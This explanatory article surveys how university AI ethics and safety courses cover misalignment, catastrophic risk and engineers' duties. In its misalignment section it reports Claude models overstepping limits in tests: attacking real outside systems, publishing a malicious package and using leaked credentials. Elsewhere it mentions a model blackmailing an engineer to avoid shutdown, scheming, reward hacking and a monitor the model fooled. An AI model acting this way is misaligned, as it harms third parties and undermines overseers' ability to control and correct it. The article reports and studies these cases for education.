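# How University AI Ethics Courses Treat Catastrophic Risk and Engineers' Responsibility

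## What AI ethics courses are and which risks they could cover

AI ethics courses teach university students to recognise the harms that artificial intelligence can cause and to reason about what its builders owe to everyone else. Some courses last a semester, while others are a single class meeting within a course on robotics or programming. Possible topics range from privacy and biased hiring software to the loss of human control over AI systems, and no course has room for all of them, so instructors have to choose. They also decide, often without saying so, whether to ask future engineers only to design carefully or also to be ready to object and, in some cases, to quit.

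### Three forms of course

A standalone course is one whose main subject is ethics. Computer science departments offer slightly more of these courses than humanities departments do. In *Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2023) gathered 166 AI ethics courses from 105 universities and found 71 in computer science, 62 in the humanities, 28 shared between departments and only 5 in law. Their sample is weighted heavily toward North America and dates from early 2021, so the split may have changed since.

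An embedded module is much smaller, with one or a few ethics sessions inside a technical course. Harvard made this form popular with its Embedded EthiCS programme, which began in 2017. In *Embedded EthiCS*, Grosz and colleagues (2019) trace the programme to two elective courses, one on privacy and one on the design of intelligent systems. The instructors noticed that even in those courses, students who cared about ethics lost sight of it as soon as they had a technical problem to solve. They also saw that most computer science courses contain material that could raise an ethical question. So they spread short ethics sessions across the curriculum to make ethical thinking a habit.

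In a typical module, a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy agrees with the professor on an ethical problem raised by the course material, leads one or two class meetings on it and sets an assignment. In the machine learning course, for instance, students considered an employer whose hiring results correlated with applicants' race, and asked whether this was wrong under each of two rival theories of discrimination. They then had to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices. Grosz and colleagues found that modules worked best when the professor attended and the assignment counted towards the grade, because students otherwise treated the session as optional.

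One doctoral student wrote Harvard's first four modules in the spring of 2017, and within three semesters the pilot had reached 14 courses. Harvard now typically runs modules in 24 courses a year, according to *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025). Funding from the Mozilla Foundation and the US National Science Foundation helped the model spread, and Harvard's team advised Stanford, Toronto, the Technion in Israel and Nebraska–Lincoln, among others. The University of Toronto planned that, by 2025, a typical computer science student would take at least one module in each year of the degree.

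Part of the modules' appeal is that a department can add them without waiting to hire staff or approve new courses, according to Matthew Kopec, who directs the Harvard programme (*Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated*, Harvard Gazette, 2025). Computer scientists once had to be persuaded to give up the class time, but Kopec reports that since ChatGPT's release, more of them want modules than the programme can supply.

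*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) objects that sessions in this format are too closely tied to one technical context to give students a general framework they can use in others, and that institutions can let commercial or technical priorities displace them. Grosz and colleagues expected repetition across many courses to provide what no single session could, but they called this a hypothesis. In their pilot surveys, they mostly asked students whether the sessions were interesting, though later researchers have tested for more than interest.

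*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites two recent estimates of how many computing programmes require ethics teaching. In a review of 250 computing programmes, 33% required a standalone computing ethics course. In a sample of 100 US bachelor's programmes, 55% required some form of ethics teaching, including embedded sessions. Because the samples differ, the gap between the figures does not measure how much embedding adds.

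AI safety courses are a newer type, and they mainly teach how to prevent AI systems from failing or acting against human intentions, including at large scale. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) examines courses at Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon and a student-led one at Berkeley, and finds that they follow a common sequence. Students learn how current models work, then study safety concepts such as robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). They also design tests or analyse failures. The paper treats AI safety as a complement to AI ethics, which it describes as dealing with values, norms and effects on society.

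Computer scientists usually teach AI safety courses, and employees of AI companies often take part. Harvard's autumn 2025 course, for example, was taught by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI. He disclosed this as a potential conflict of interest on the course page, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025). The head teaching assistant, in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, described the course as the university's first, eight years after Embedded EthiCS began. Guest lecturers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two smaller safety organisations. This arrangement gives students unusually current technical knowledge, but it also means that students who may soon have to decide whether to work for such a company hear about the risks partly from its employees.

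### From the employer's interest to the public's safety

These courses draw largely on older branches of engineering for what they teach about professional duty, and that duty has changed over time. By 1915 every major engineering society in the United States had a code of ethics, and the early codes were mostly about clients and colleagues. The American Society of Civil Engineers' 1914 code forbade members to supplant another engineer, undercut a rival's fees or advertise in self-praise (ASCE, 2007). The electrical engineers' 1912 code stayed essentially the same until 1950, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*. According to *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (Cech and Finelli, 2022), many past codes made the interests of employers and clients the engineer's highest obligation. Most modern codes put public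 welfare first.

The change took decades and its motives were mixed. In 1946 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) approved a short set of canons drafted by a joint committee of the profession, and in 1964 it replaced them with a full code. According to ASCE (2011), by the 1970s scandals had shaken public confidence in engineers, and government lawyers were challenging the rules on fees and competition under antitrust law. One of these disputes, over NSPE's ban on competitive bidding, reached the US Supreme Court. *Evolution of the NSPE Code of Ethics* (NSPE, 2026) describes how the society defended the ban as a safety measure, arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners. This argument also served to protect engineers' fees. The court rejected it in 1978, and the ban ended.

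Civil engineers must still act "as a faithful agent or trustee" for their clients, but this loyalty now comes second. ASCE (2014) explains that it may never conflict with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". The National Society of Professional Engineers opens its canons with an almost identical statement of this duty.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener laid the foundations of computing ethics in the 1940s, and universities have taught some version of it for more than half a century. AI ethics became a large subject only in the 2010s. Dougherty attributes the present movement to conspicuous failures of algorithms in public use, calls from computer scientists to re-examine professional responsibility, and a growing sense that students were not applying what they learned in standalone ethics courses to their technical work.

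Computing has adopted the language of professional duty but few of the norms and institutions that support it in other professions. Basl and colleagues point out that medicine, law and aviation have settled norms and policies to guide practitioners, while most of computing has nothing equivalent. An AI engineer who takes the paramount duty seriously therefore has fewer precedents for what it requires and fewer institutions to turn to.

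### Misalignment and catastrophic risk

While planning the Harvard course, Barak published an online post, *Call for suggestions*, that listed the ways AI could go wrong: malfunction, misuse, social upheaval, an arms race, surveillance, bias, misalignment, and loss of control. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend.

On a generous reading, that covers a self-driving car that dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet while trying to pull over, a case Harvard students have discussed in an embedded module. But the term usually refers to a more troubling case, in which a capable system works steadily towards a result nobody wanted.

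*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) documents four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The model was told there was no internet access, but there was because of a misconfiguration. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

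Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. The company then reran the model from points in the record, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic then attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and the other was recklessness. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that a company with the same name as the fictional target must be part of the exercise.

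The limits of the case matter as much. People had opened the connection by mistake, and they had switched off the usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although it has signed an agreement with the evaluator METR for an independent investigation.

So misalignment is an observed problem. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. None of these incidents came near that scale, and AI catastrophes remain forecasts. The argument connecting the two is that more capable systems with the same defects and wider access to the world could do damage that nobody can stop or undo. How convincing this is depends a good deal on whether training removes the defects faster than capabilities grow and whether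 safeguards hold.

Each side can cite evidence from the incident. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still high. One type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was fake.

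AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without being misaligned, because a system that does exactly what its user wants could help that user kill a great many people. A course can therefore teach either topic without the other, for example by covering only catastrophes that result from misuse and war. Educators disagree about how much time forecasts of catastrophe deserve.

### What an engineer can do

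Suppose an engineer preparing one of these security tests discovers the open connection. The obvious response is to change the design by closing the connection, stating in the instructions which systems the model may attack (none of the four prompts did), and adding a monitor. Embedded modules prepare students mainly for design changes like these, since their stated purpose is to catch harms while the design is still easy to alter.

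An engineer who lacks the authority to fix a problem can next raise it with a manager or client. NSPE notes that most professional codes recognise a duty to do so, but it can be difficult. David Malan, who teaches Harvard's large introductory computing course, told the Harvard Gazette that graduates often do not feel in a position to question what a manager asks of them. He added ethics questions to the problem sets so that students would think about such situations well in advance.

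If a manager dismisses a concern, the engineer in the example might go to the board or to a regulator. This is whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act, inside or outside the organisation. Engineering codes support it, at least on paper. But most engineers do not know what legal protection they would have, according to Cech and Finelli, and many consider resistance too risky because they expect retaliation.

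Colleagues can share that risk through collective protest, such as a petition or a walkout. The engineering profession was long uneasy about such protest, and the code of the professional engineers' society had a provision against strikes until 2001.

Refusal means declining a job, a project or a task, or resigning, on ethical grounds. It need not be a last resort. Some engineers make better practices a condition of accepting an offer, or avoid certain companies from the start. Refusal keeps the engineer from taking part in the work, but it does not remove the risk, and a less scrupulous replacement may do the same work. It puts pressure on an employer mainly when the engineer is hard to replace or when others also refuse.

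Which of these steps is right depends partly on one's ethical theory. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone it affects, so a utilitarian engineer would compare the likely damage to outsiders with the value of the test to find the response that does the most good overall. In duty-based ethics, some acts are required or forbidden whatever the balance of benefits, so exposing strangers' computers to attack without their consent may be wrong even if the research would prevent greater harm.

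The central question in virtue ethics is what an honest, careful or courageous person would do. These character traits are understood as stable dispositions that people acquire through practice. In *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, Ferdman and Ratti (2024) borrow this idea for teaching without endorsing the whole theory. They argue that students should practise ethical judgement as they practise programming, until it becomes characteristic of them. They also warn that embedded modules tend to blur what an individual engineer ought to do with what a society has to decide together. For example, they hold that how self-driving cars should behave in traffic is a question for institutions and public policy, which engineers cannot settle through good character.

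## What AI ethics syllabi contain

Most of the evidence about what AI ethics courses teach comes from studies that count or describe the contents of course documents such as syllabi. These studies suggest that courses deal mainly with harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. They are much less informative about misalignment and catastrophic risk, because most of the researchers were studying something else. Their categories split these two subjects up or include them under broader topics, which makes the headline figures easy to misread.

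Even a single syllabus can be hard to classify. One in *Inside the Data Science Ethics Syllabi* lists "The Alignment Problem" as its first topic and explains it partly as a gap between human values and the values built into algorithms. That explanation could equally describe a capable system pursuing a goal its developers never intended or a hiring program that repeats old prejudices. "AI Safety" appears two lines later without explanation. To classify such a syllabus, a researcher needs a codebook, a list of categories with rules for what belongs in each. The result depends heavily on whether the codebook has a category for alignment.

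### The first counts

The syllabi in the early studies predate ChatGPT, so their figures are now history, but later researchers reused both the data and the methods.

For *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses*, Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 186 AI, machine learning and data science courses at the 20 US computer science programmes that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked highest. In 36 of them, the syllabus or course description mentioned an ethics-related topic such as privacy, fairness or bias. Some of those 36 were ethics courses, and only 12% of the technical courses mentioned such a topic, even though the researchers counted doubtful cases as mentioning ethics.

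These figures measure how often machine learning courses mentioned ethics, but not which risks they covered. They may also leave out some relevant teaching. An instructor who spent a week on making models robust against attack was teaching something central to AI safety, but might not have labelled it ethics.

Much of the other early research relied on a single spreadsheet. Javed and colleagues recount that in late 2017 an opinion piece in the *New York Times* accused academics of being "asleep at the wheel" on the ethics of technology. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, then set up the spreadsheet as a public list to which instructors could add their courses. By January 2021 it had 259 entries, and the subjects ranged well beyond AI to include internet law and the ethics of video games.

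For *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) analysed 115 syllabi from this list by hand. They sorted the content into 15 topics, including philosophy, professional ethics, and civic responsibility and misinformation. The study covered technology ethics as a whole, so AI was only one subject among many. The same three researchers soon examined the AI courses more closely.

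For this second study, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than "If Time Allows"*, took the AI courses from both earlier collections and removed duplicates. That left 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 US universities and 20 technical courses with some ethics content at 12. Two of the researchers read the material without fixed categories, built a codebook from what they found and then applied it to every course. For the standalone courses they arrived at eight categories:

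| Category | Share of the 31 courses | Content in the category that bears on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 87% | None mentioned |
| Automation and robots | 71% | Autonomous weapons |
| Law and policy | 55% | Who should regulate AI |
| Philosophy and morality | 45% | The possible existential threat from AI |
| Consequences of algorithms | 45% | None mentioned |
| Privacy | 32% | None mentioned |
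| Future of AI | 26% | Superintelligence and the singularity |
| History of AI | 19% | None mentioned |

A course could count toward the 26% for "future of AI" without mentioning danger, so the figure does not measure how many courses taught catastrophic risk. The category includes superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the singularity (a hypothetical point at which technological progress runs beyond human control), but it also includes the future of jobs and general speculation about coming technologies. One example the researchers cite is a reading about the public quarrel between Elon Musk, who wanted AI regulated in advance, and Mark Zuckerberg, who thought Musk's fears were harmful.

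The researchers classified the existential threat from AI under philosophy and morality, together with human dignity and the meaning of life. They do not report how many courses in that category discussed the threat, or how many fell into both categories.

This makes it impossible to work out how many courses discuss catastrophe. The 26% corresponds to 8 courses and the 45% to 14. If every one of them discussed catastrophe and no course was in both groups, the total would be 22 of 31, or 71%. If only a few did, and those few were in both groups, the total could be two or three. Autonomous weapons, which some instructors would also treat as a catastrophic risk, are in a third category, which widens the range further.

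Garrett and colleagues also left out any category that appeared in fewer than five syllabi. Four of the 31 courses, or 13% of the sample, could therefore have had a unit on alignment without the topic appearing in the results. The researchers warn that the categories overlap and that the percentages are not a strong signal of relative importance. The safest finding is that bias is a prominent topic, since 27 courses listed it.

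In the technical courses, the most common topics were bias, fairness and privacy, often apparently taught as mathematical problems. Three courses taught differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Most of the courses left ethics to the last two classes, and one scheduled it only "if time allows". Garrett and colleagues also compared their results with a survey of AI ethics guidelines to find omissions. They listed accessibility, diversity in the AI workforce and the environment, but not catastrophic risk.

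### Recent syllabi from India and the United States

Newer studies cover courses that instructors have had time to revise since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The largest hand-coded study among them, *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025), examined 3,395 computing syllabi, current as of June 2025, from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions. Only 75 syllabi (2.2%) had any substantive content on AI ethics.

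That share is much lower than the 12% that Saltz and colleagues found in the United States six years earlier, but the gap is weak evidence of which country does better, because the two studies counted different kinds of courses. The American study covered only AI, machine learning and data science courses. The Indian study included computer science and related fields generally, where many courses have no obvious reason to discuss AI ethics.

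A more serious concern is how little time the courses spend on AI ethics. Of the 75 courses, 60% covered it in a single session, 20% in two, and about 13% over a week. Only 7%, roughly five courses, were about AI ethics throughout. More than 90% of the syllabi listed no reading specific to ethics, and none described an assessment that tested it. Some instructors may well include an ethics question in the final exam without mentioning it in the syllabus. Still, Harvard found with its embedded modules that students treated ethics sessions as optional when they did not count towards the grade.

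Privacy, law and data governance was the most common theme, appearing in 42% of the 75 courses. Accountability and policy appeared in 32%, and ethical frameworks and human–AI interaction in 24% each. Only 18% covered bias and fairness, whereas 87% of the American standalone courses covered bias. Differences between countries may explain part of this gap, but an instructor with one session also has to leave out most of what a semester-long course can cover.

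Mittal and colleagues placed 12 of the courses (16%) in a category for AI safety and robustness. The category covers mostly technical topics, including reliability, resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, and safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while avoiding dangerous actions. AI safety courses also teach much of this, but a student can learn all of it without hearing that a system might competently pursue the wrong goal.

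Mittal and colleagues put "value misalignment" in a separate category, concerns specific to generative AI, along with misinformation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read so that it follows them). Eight courses fell in this category, but the study does not report how many of them mentioned misalignment. Even if all eight did, and all 12 safety courses did too, the total would be at most 20 of the 75 courses.

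Catastrophic risk has no category of its own. In their literature review, the researchers argue that AI ethics teaching is urgent, citing a test in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down and a California policy report that warned of biological and nuclear dangers. But their results don't show whether any of the 75 courses discussed such dangers.

The American counterpart is much smaller but has a category for the future. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) analysed 24 syllabi from 2023 to 2025. Hooper found them in the first ten pages of Google results for "AI ethics course", "AI ethics syllabus" and "AI ethics curriculum". Fourteen of the courses came from outside science and engineering, and 22 came from universities in the top research tier.

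Hooper assigned each syllabus topic to one of four categories that Tuovinen and Rohunen proposed in 2021. "Timeless foundations", which covers definitions and ethical theories, had 56 topics. "Practical guidance", which covers principles and guidelines such as fairness and responsible design, had 93. "Here and now", which covers present applications and their harms, from predictive policing to AI-written essays, had the most, with 127. "Beyond the horizon", which covers the future of AI, had 9.

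The four numbers add up to 285, so the nine topics beyond the horizon made up about 3% of the total. Hooper counted each topic once per syllabus, but one syllabus could contribute several topics. Given the published totals, the share of courses that listed any topic beyond the horizon could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if one of the 24 courses listed all nine, to 38%, if nine courses listed one each.

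At least 15 of the 24 syllabi listed no such topic. The 3% does not measure teaching time, because each topic counted once whether it filled four weeks or ten minutes.

The codebook also classifies artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, as a hypothetical subject. Its "beyond the horizon" category covers the future potential of AI and the ethics of "hypothetical scenarios", and its signal words are futuristic concepts like the singularity and AGI. "Here and now" excludes purely futuristic or hypothetical scenarios, and "practical guidance" excludes speculation about future risks without actionable recommendations. A class on governing AGI therefore counts as hypothetical, even if the students spend it reading the safety plans of companies that are trying to build AGI.

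On the other hand, a class on a model that deceives its testers today, or breaks into real companies as Anthropic's models did in 2026, would belong under "here and now", as one of more than a hundred topics, most of them about quite different harms. So the nine topics undercount misalignment to the extent that instructors teach it as a present problem. They may also overcount it, since Hooper puts human enhancement and other futuristic subjects in the same category. The scheme made more sense in 2021, when most people saw AGI as distant speculation.

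Individual coding decisions also matter because the "beyond the horizon" category has so few topics. Hooper coded all the syllabi alone, and a second scholar reviewed the decisions and agreed with at least 70% of them. That level of agreement is a common standard in qualitative research and probably adequate for the larger categories, but moving five topics into "beyond the horizon" would raise its count by more than half.

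Hooper was asking about the environment, which also accounted for nine topics, eight of them under "here and now". Hooper therefore calls environmental content marginal and recommends more of it, but mentions the equally small number of topics about the future only in passing. Hooper's 34-item checklist for instructors reviewing their courses includes "the singularity and existential risk". It also mentions professional ethics, but has no item on reporting a danger or refusing work.

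To settle the matter, a study would need separate codes for misalignment in existing systems, loss of control over future ones, and catastrophic misuse. It would also need to count courses as well as topics, and preferably class hours. Until then, the recent counts are best used as limits on how common this coverage is. However they are interpreted, most Indian courses with AI ethics content did not list misalignment, and most of the American courses listed nothing about AGI or the more distant future.

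### Sorting syllabi by software

Researchers with hundreds of syllabi often use software to sort them. The usual tool is a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. If "privacy", "data" and "law" often appear together, the program puts them in one list, called a topic. It uses no information about what the words mean, so researchers have to read each list and name it. This method is attractive because researchers don't have to decide beforehand which subjects matter. But they do have to choose the number of topics, and that choice determines whether a rare subject gets a topic of its own.

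Javed and colleagues, whose 166 courses supplied the departmental split described earlier, used a topic model and settled on ten topics. They set aside five that concerned running a course, with words such as "grade", "email" and "plagiarism". The other five were left to represent everything the courses taught: media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. "Ethics" was not a topic because topics are built from words that distinguish some documents from others, and the word does little to distinguish one ethics syllabus from another.

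The philosophy topic is the most likely to cover catastrophic risk, since its leading words include "human", "machine", "future" and "robot". Javed and colleagues suggest that these words may reflect worries about machines superior to humans, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They add that the words could equally come from classes on programming ethics into machines, or on using robots for eldercare and war. The software cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

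Philosophy made up 31% of the content in courses that several departments taught together, compared with 17% to 19% in courses that computer science, humanities or law departments taught alone. If catastrophic risk is part of the philosophy content, computer science students may encounter it more often in shared courses, but this is a guess based on a few ambiguous words.

The largest collection is in a Canadian report, *The Ethical Skills We Are Not Teaching* (Suárez and Varona, 2021). It covers 503 courses, 361 of them in the United States, from 66 universities in 16 countries, and is broad enough to include courses on software engineering and computer security. The documents are very short, totaling 31,430 words, or about 62 per course, and most of the text is catalogue descriptions. Only 76 courses listed learning outcomes separately.

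Suárez and Varona's model had eight topics. None of the ten leading words in any topic refers specifically to misalignment, loss of control or catastrophe. The first topic, the most representative of the collection, consists of very general words such as "technology", "society", "science" and "issue". The only concrete ethical concerns they found in the lists were security, privacy and trust, all in one topic about computer security.

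A model like this would miss catastrophic risk even if several courses taught it, because the topic would take up so little of the text. In a hypothetical set of 100 syllabi of 300 words each, five might include a 20-word entry on the loss of human control over AI. Those entries would total 100 of the 30,000 words, or a third of 1%.

Now a researcher asks for five topics, so each will cover about 6,000 words on average. If one topic covered only the 100 words about loss of control, the other four would have to describe the remaining 29,900, and the model would fit almost all of the text worse. Five large topics fit better, so those 100 words end up in the topic with the most similar vocabulary, probably the one with "human", "machine" and "future".

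If the word "superintelligence" occurred ten times in that topic, it would account for 10 of 6,000 words, or about 0.17%. Researchers usually name a topic after reading its 10 or 15 most probable words. In the Canadian report, the tenth word on each list accounts for between 1% and 1.8% of its topic, so "superintelligence" would have to be at least six times as common to make any of those lists. The researcher would name the topic "philosophy", and the results would not show the five entries on loss of control.

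More topics would help, since a model with 50 might include one for catastrophic risk. But researchers tend to choose the number by a coherence score, which measures how consistently a topic's leading words occur together. Suárez and Varona tried larger models, with up to 38 topics, but the score rose only from 0.34 to at most 0.38, so they kept eight. This is a reasonable way to summarise a collection, but it makes uncommon subjects harder to find. When a topic model of this size shows no trace of catastrophic risk, the subject may be missing from the courses or merely rare.

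The same problem limits what these studies can show about engineers' duties. Responsibility is one of the five content topics that Javed and colleagues found, and Suárez and Varona report that the skills in course goals and outcomes tend to converge on it. In Javed and colleagues' study, the topic's leading words include "build", "explain", "user", "principle" and "law", which suggest careful design and compliance more than objecting to an employer's plans. But a class on whistleblowing would not show up in the model's results any more than a class on superintelligence would. Suárez and Varona also complain that the course descriptions don't indicate how students are supposed to learn responsibility or exercise it at work.

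This evidence does not support their conclusion that universities are not teaching the ethical skills that future AI workers need. A 62-word catalogue entry can show that a university describes its course vaguely, and many clearly do, but the teaching may still be excellent.

An earlier study by Kerrie Hooper and S. J. Lunn, *Values in Education* (2024), also used language-processing software to compare AI ethics syllabi from before and after ChatGPT's release. In a brief account of the study, Hooper reports that the topics changed and that the two researchers called for more attention to global impact and sustainability. The account includes no figure for misalignment or catastrophic risk.

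Language models can also score syllabi against a written standard, which a topic model cannot do. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score 24 US syllabi from 0 to 3 on each of 20 criteria concerning inclusive teaching and the treatment of fairness. The model scored each syllabus four times, once each in the role of an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator.

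The model scored the same syllabi markedly lower on the accessibility of course resources in the role of department chair than in the role of instructor. Andrews and colleagues interpret this as a useful variety of perspectives and suggest that chairs may give accessibility less priority. A simpler explanation is that a model's scores depend on the prompt. The study has no scores from real department chairs, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

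The model had a bigger problem with counting. When the researchers asked for general trends, it reported more syllabi than the collection contained, so they wrote much more specific prompts and checked the counts by hand. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it came out in 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the error reflects the limits of that model more than those of the method. A better model with a suitable codebook could probably search thousands of syllabi for misalignment at little cost, as long as researchers checked a sample of its decisions.

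This study could not have shown much about catastrophic risk, because Andrews and colleagues found many of their syllabi with search phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus" and scored them for fairness and justice. Unsurprisingly, ethics, fairness and social impact were the most common themes in the model's output. Robustness was among the less frequent themes of the graduate courses. Justice, the researchers' main interest, was one of the two least common.

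### What the documents leave out

Several of these studies share data, so the evidence is narrower than the number of studies makes it look. Fiesler's list supplied the 115 syllabi in the first large hand count, many of the standalone courses that Garrett and colleagues studied, and 123 of the 166 syllabi that Javed and colleagues analysed with a topic model. If these studies all find that a subject is rare, that may be because they counted the same courses.

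The list also depends on volunteers. Garrett and colleagues note that it probably over-represents instructors who are active on social media and comfortable sharing their materials. Javed and colleagues suspect that law professors seldom thought of adding their courses, which would help explain why their sample has so few law courses. They searched for and added 43 courses, mainly to cover more of the world, but 116 of their 166 courses still came from North America.

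Researchers who avoided the list were still limited to what universities publish. Fewer than half of the 100 Indian institutions had accessible curricula or detailed syllabi on their official websites. Many universities elsewhere keep syllabi in password-protected teaching systems. Both Javed's group and the Canadian researchers used only English documents. Andrews and colleagues asked for syllabi at a conference and online but received very few. Nobody knows whether instructors who keep their syllabi private teach more or less about catastrophic risk than those who publish them.

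Because of the search terms used to find syllabi, the figures describe AI ethics courses and probably underestimate what students can learn about catastrophic risk at a university as a whole. Someone who searches for "AI ethics course" will probably not find a course called "AI Safety" or "AI Alignment", and an instructor who teaches one may not think to add it to a list of ethics classes. Yet these are the courses most likely to cover misalignment at length. A university could teach the subject thoroughly in its computer science department and still appear to ignore it in a syllabus study.

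These studies are also out of date. Their newest syllabi are from 2025, before AI models broke into outside companies during tests. Most instructors in the Garrett sample with published reading lists used current events as case studies, and instructors who do this have had much new material since then.

Finally, a syllabus shows only what an instructor planned to teach. The instructor may run out of time before the last topic, which is where technical courses tend to put ethics, or may spend an unplanned hour on a current news story. Syllabi also seldom show how an instructor presents a subject. A class titled "superintelligence" might treat it as the most important problem of the century or as a fantasy that distracts from real harms, and every study described here would count both classes the same way.

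## Courses built around AI safety

Most of the AI safety courses that syllabus studies miss are only a few years old. In *About This Course*, a page on the website of a winter 2024 alignment course, the instructor counted the course as the fifth regular one on the subject at a major university. Three of the other four had started within the previous six months. Newer examples include UMass' *CS 690S* (2026) and Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a 2026–27 graduate course in Toronto with a week on topics such as power-seeking and whether a machine will accept correction.

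Not all of these courses deal with catastrophe. Penn's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* covers voting theory, prediction and the "off-switch game", a model of when a machine would let a person turn it off, but none of its five groups of topics is about disasters. But the opening lecture of *Safety in Generative AI*, a San Diego course (Wang, 2025), lists existential threats among four risks, along with jailbreaking (wording a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards), deepfakes and corrupted training data.

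### Japan's lean toward ethics

Tan and colleagues, who identified the common sequence in American courses, also looked at public descriptions of Japanese courses. They found that these lean toward ethics and literacy, a general understanding of what AI does and how to use it sensibly. For example, the University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice" covers hiring, policing and health care through lectures and design workshops, and students write a five-to-ten-page paper. They learn whom AI can hurt but get little practice testing models for dangerous behaviour.

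This is probably right, but the evidence is thin. The comparison has only three Japanese entries: a short intensive course, a set of electives at Tsukuba, and some non-credit seminars at Tokyo and Kyoto. Tan and colleagues call their scan illustrative, and they also used it to justify their own course. The foreign courses are also less uniform than they suggest. They write that all of these courses include at least some structured technical practice, but in their table they rate it as limited at Princeton and MIT.

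They also cite a 2021 survey of Japanese students' moral concerns about AI, in which 58% named unemployment and 3% named malicious AI. An instructor who started from those concerns would be unlikely to cover misalignment.

One course at a science and engineering university ran for seven weeks in 2024 with 35 students. The first two weeks covered machine learning. The rest was mostly about alignment, including the difference between outer alignment (whether the goal that developers specify is the one they want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues the specified goal). Students wrote no code. For the final project, each team chose a risk, worked out who might be harmed, and proposed a way to test for the problem and reduce it.

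Nineteen of the 35 students answered the survey at the end. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Because 16 students didn't reply, the share of the whole class that at least somewhat achieved the aim, by their own account, could be anywhere from 46% to 91%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the course with any gain because they didn't test students before and after it, but they still call the design effective. The students' requests were more informative. Some wanted coding or live demonstrations of a model failing, and some wanted fewer guest lectures.

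### Harvard, week by week

According to the head teaching assistant, 274 people filled in the interest form for Barak's 2025 course, and about 65 ended up in the class. Applicants first had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak showed applicants a chart of possible futures, plotted by economic growth and life expectancy, and said the course would focus on avoiding the corner where both collapse. The numbers came from OpenAI's o3 model and included up to seven billion deaths in the worst case. Barak labelled them illustrative. His proposed questions for the course included which AI capabilities could lead to catastrophe and how to find "leading indicators" of one before it happens.

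After an introduction, the class spent four sessions on existing systems: how companies train language models, how attackers defeat the safeguards, how developers write rules for a model's behaviour, and how they enforce content policies. The sixth session was on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Barak assigned a presentation and a paper on how sudden that process could be, along with two economic forecasts. "The Case Against the Singularity" was also on the reading list but was not marked for preparation.

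The eighth session covered scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, and reward hacking, in which it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The planned student experiment was meant to show that impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. Later sessions covered the economy, interpretability, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military and surveillance uses, and the last was called "AI 2035".

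Catastrophic risk had no session to itself. Barak had planned to cover it in the fourth session, together with responsible scaling (company commitments to add safeguards as models grow more capable). But a group exercise ran long, so he moved the material to October 16, as he writes in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025).

Students in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) read and commented on papers each week, reproduced a published result, and then wrote a research paper of their own. In one project, a team studied how one model can pick up another's hidden traits, such as a liking for owls, from data that looks like meaningless lists of numbers.

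Responsibility in this course mostly means doing safety research. Barak wrote that he would consider the course a great success if its graduates worked in AI safety in any capacity, including at universities, nonprofits, governments or OpenAI's competitors. In one class, students also practiced setting rules by drafting specifications for how a model should behave. The listed topics don't include whistleblowing or refusing work, so a student could learn to detect a deceptive model without discussing what to do if a manager releases it anyway.

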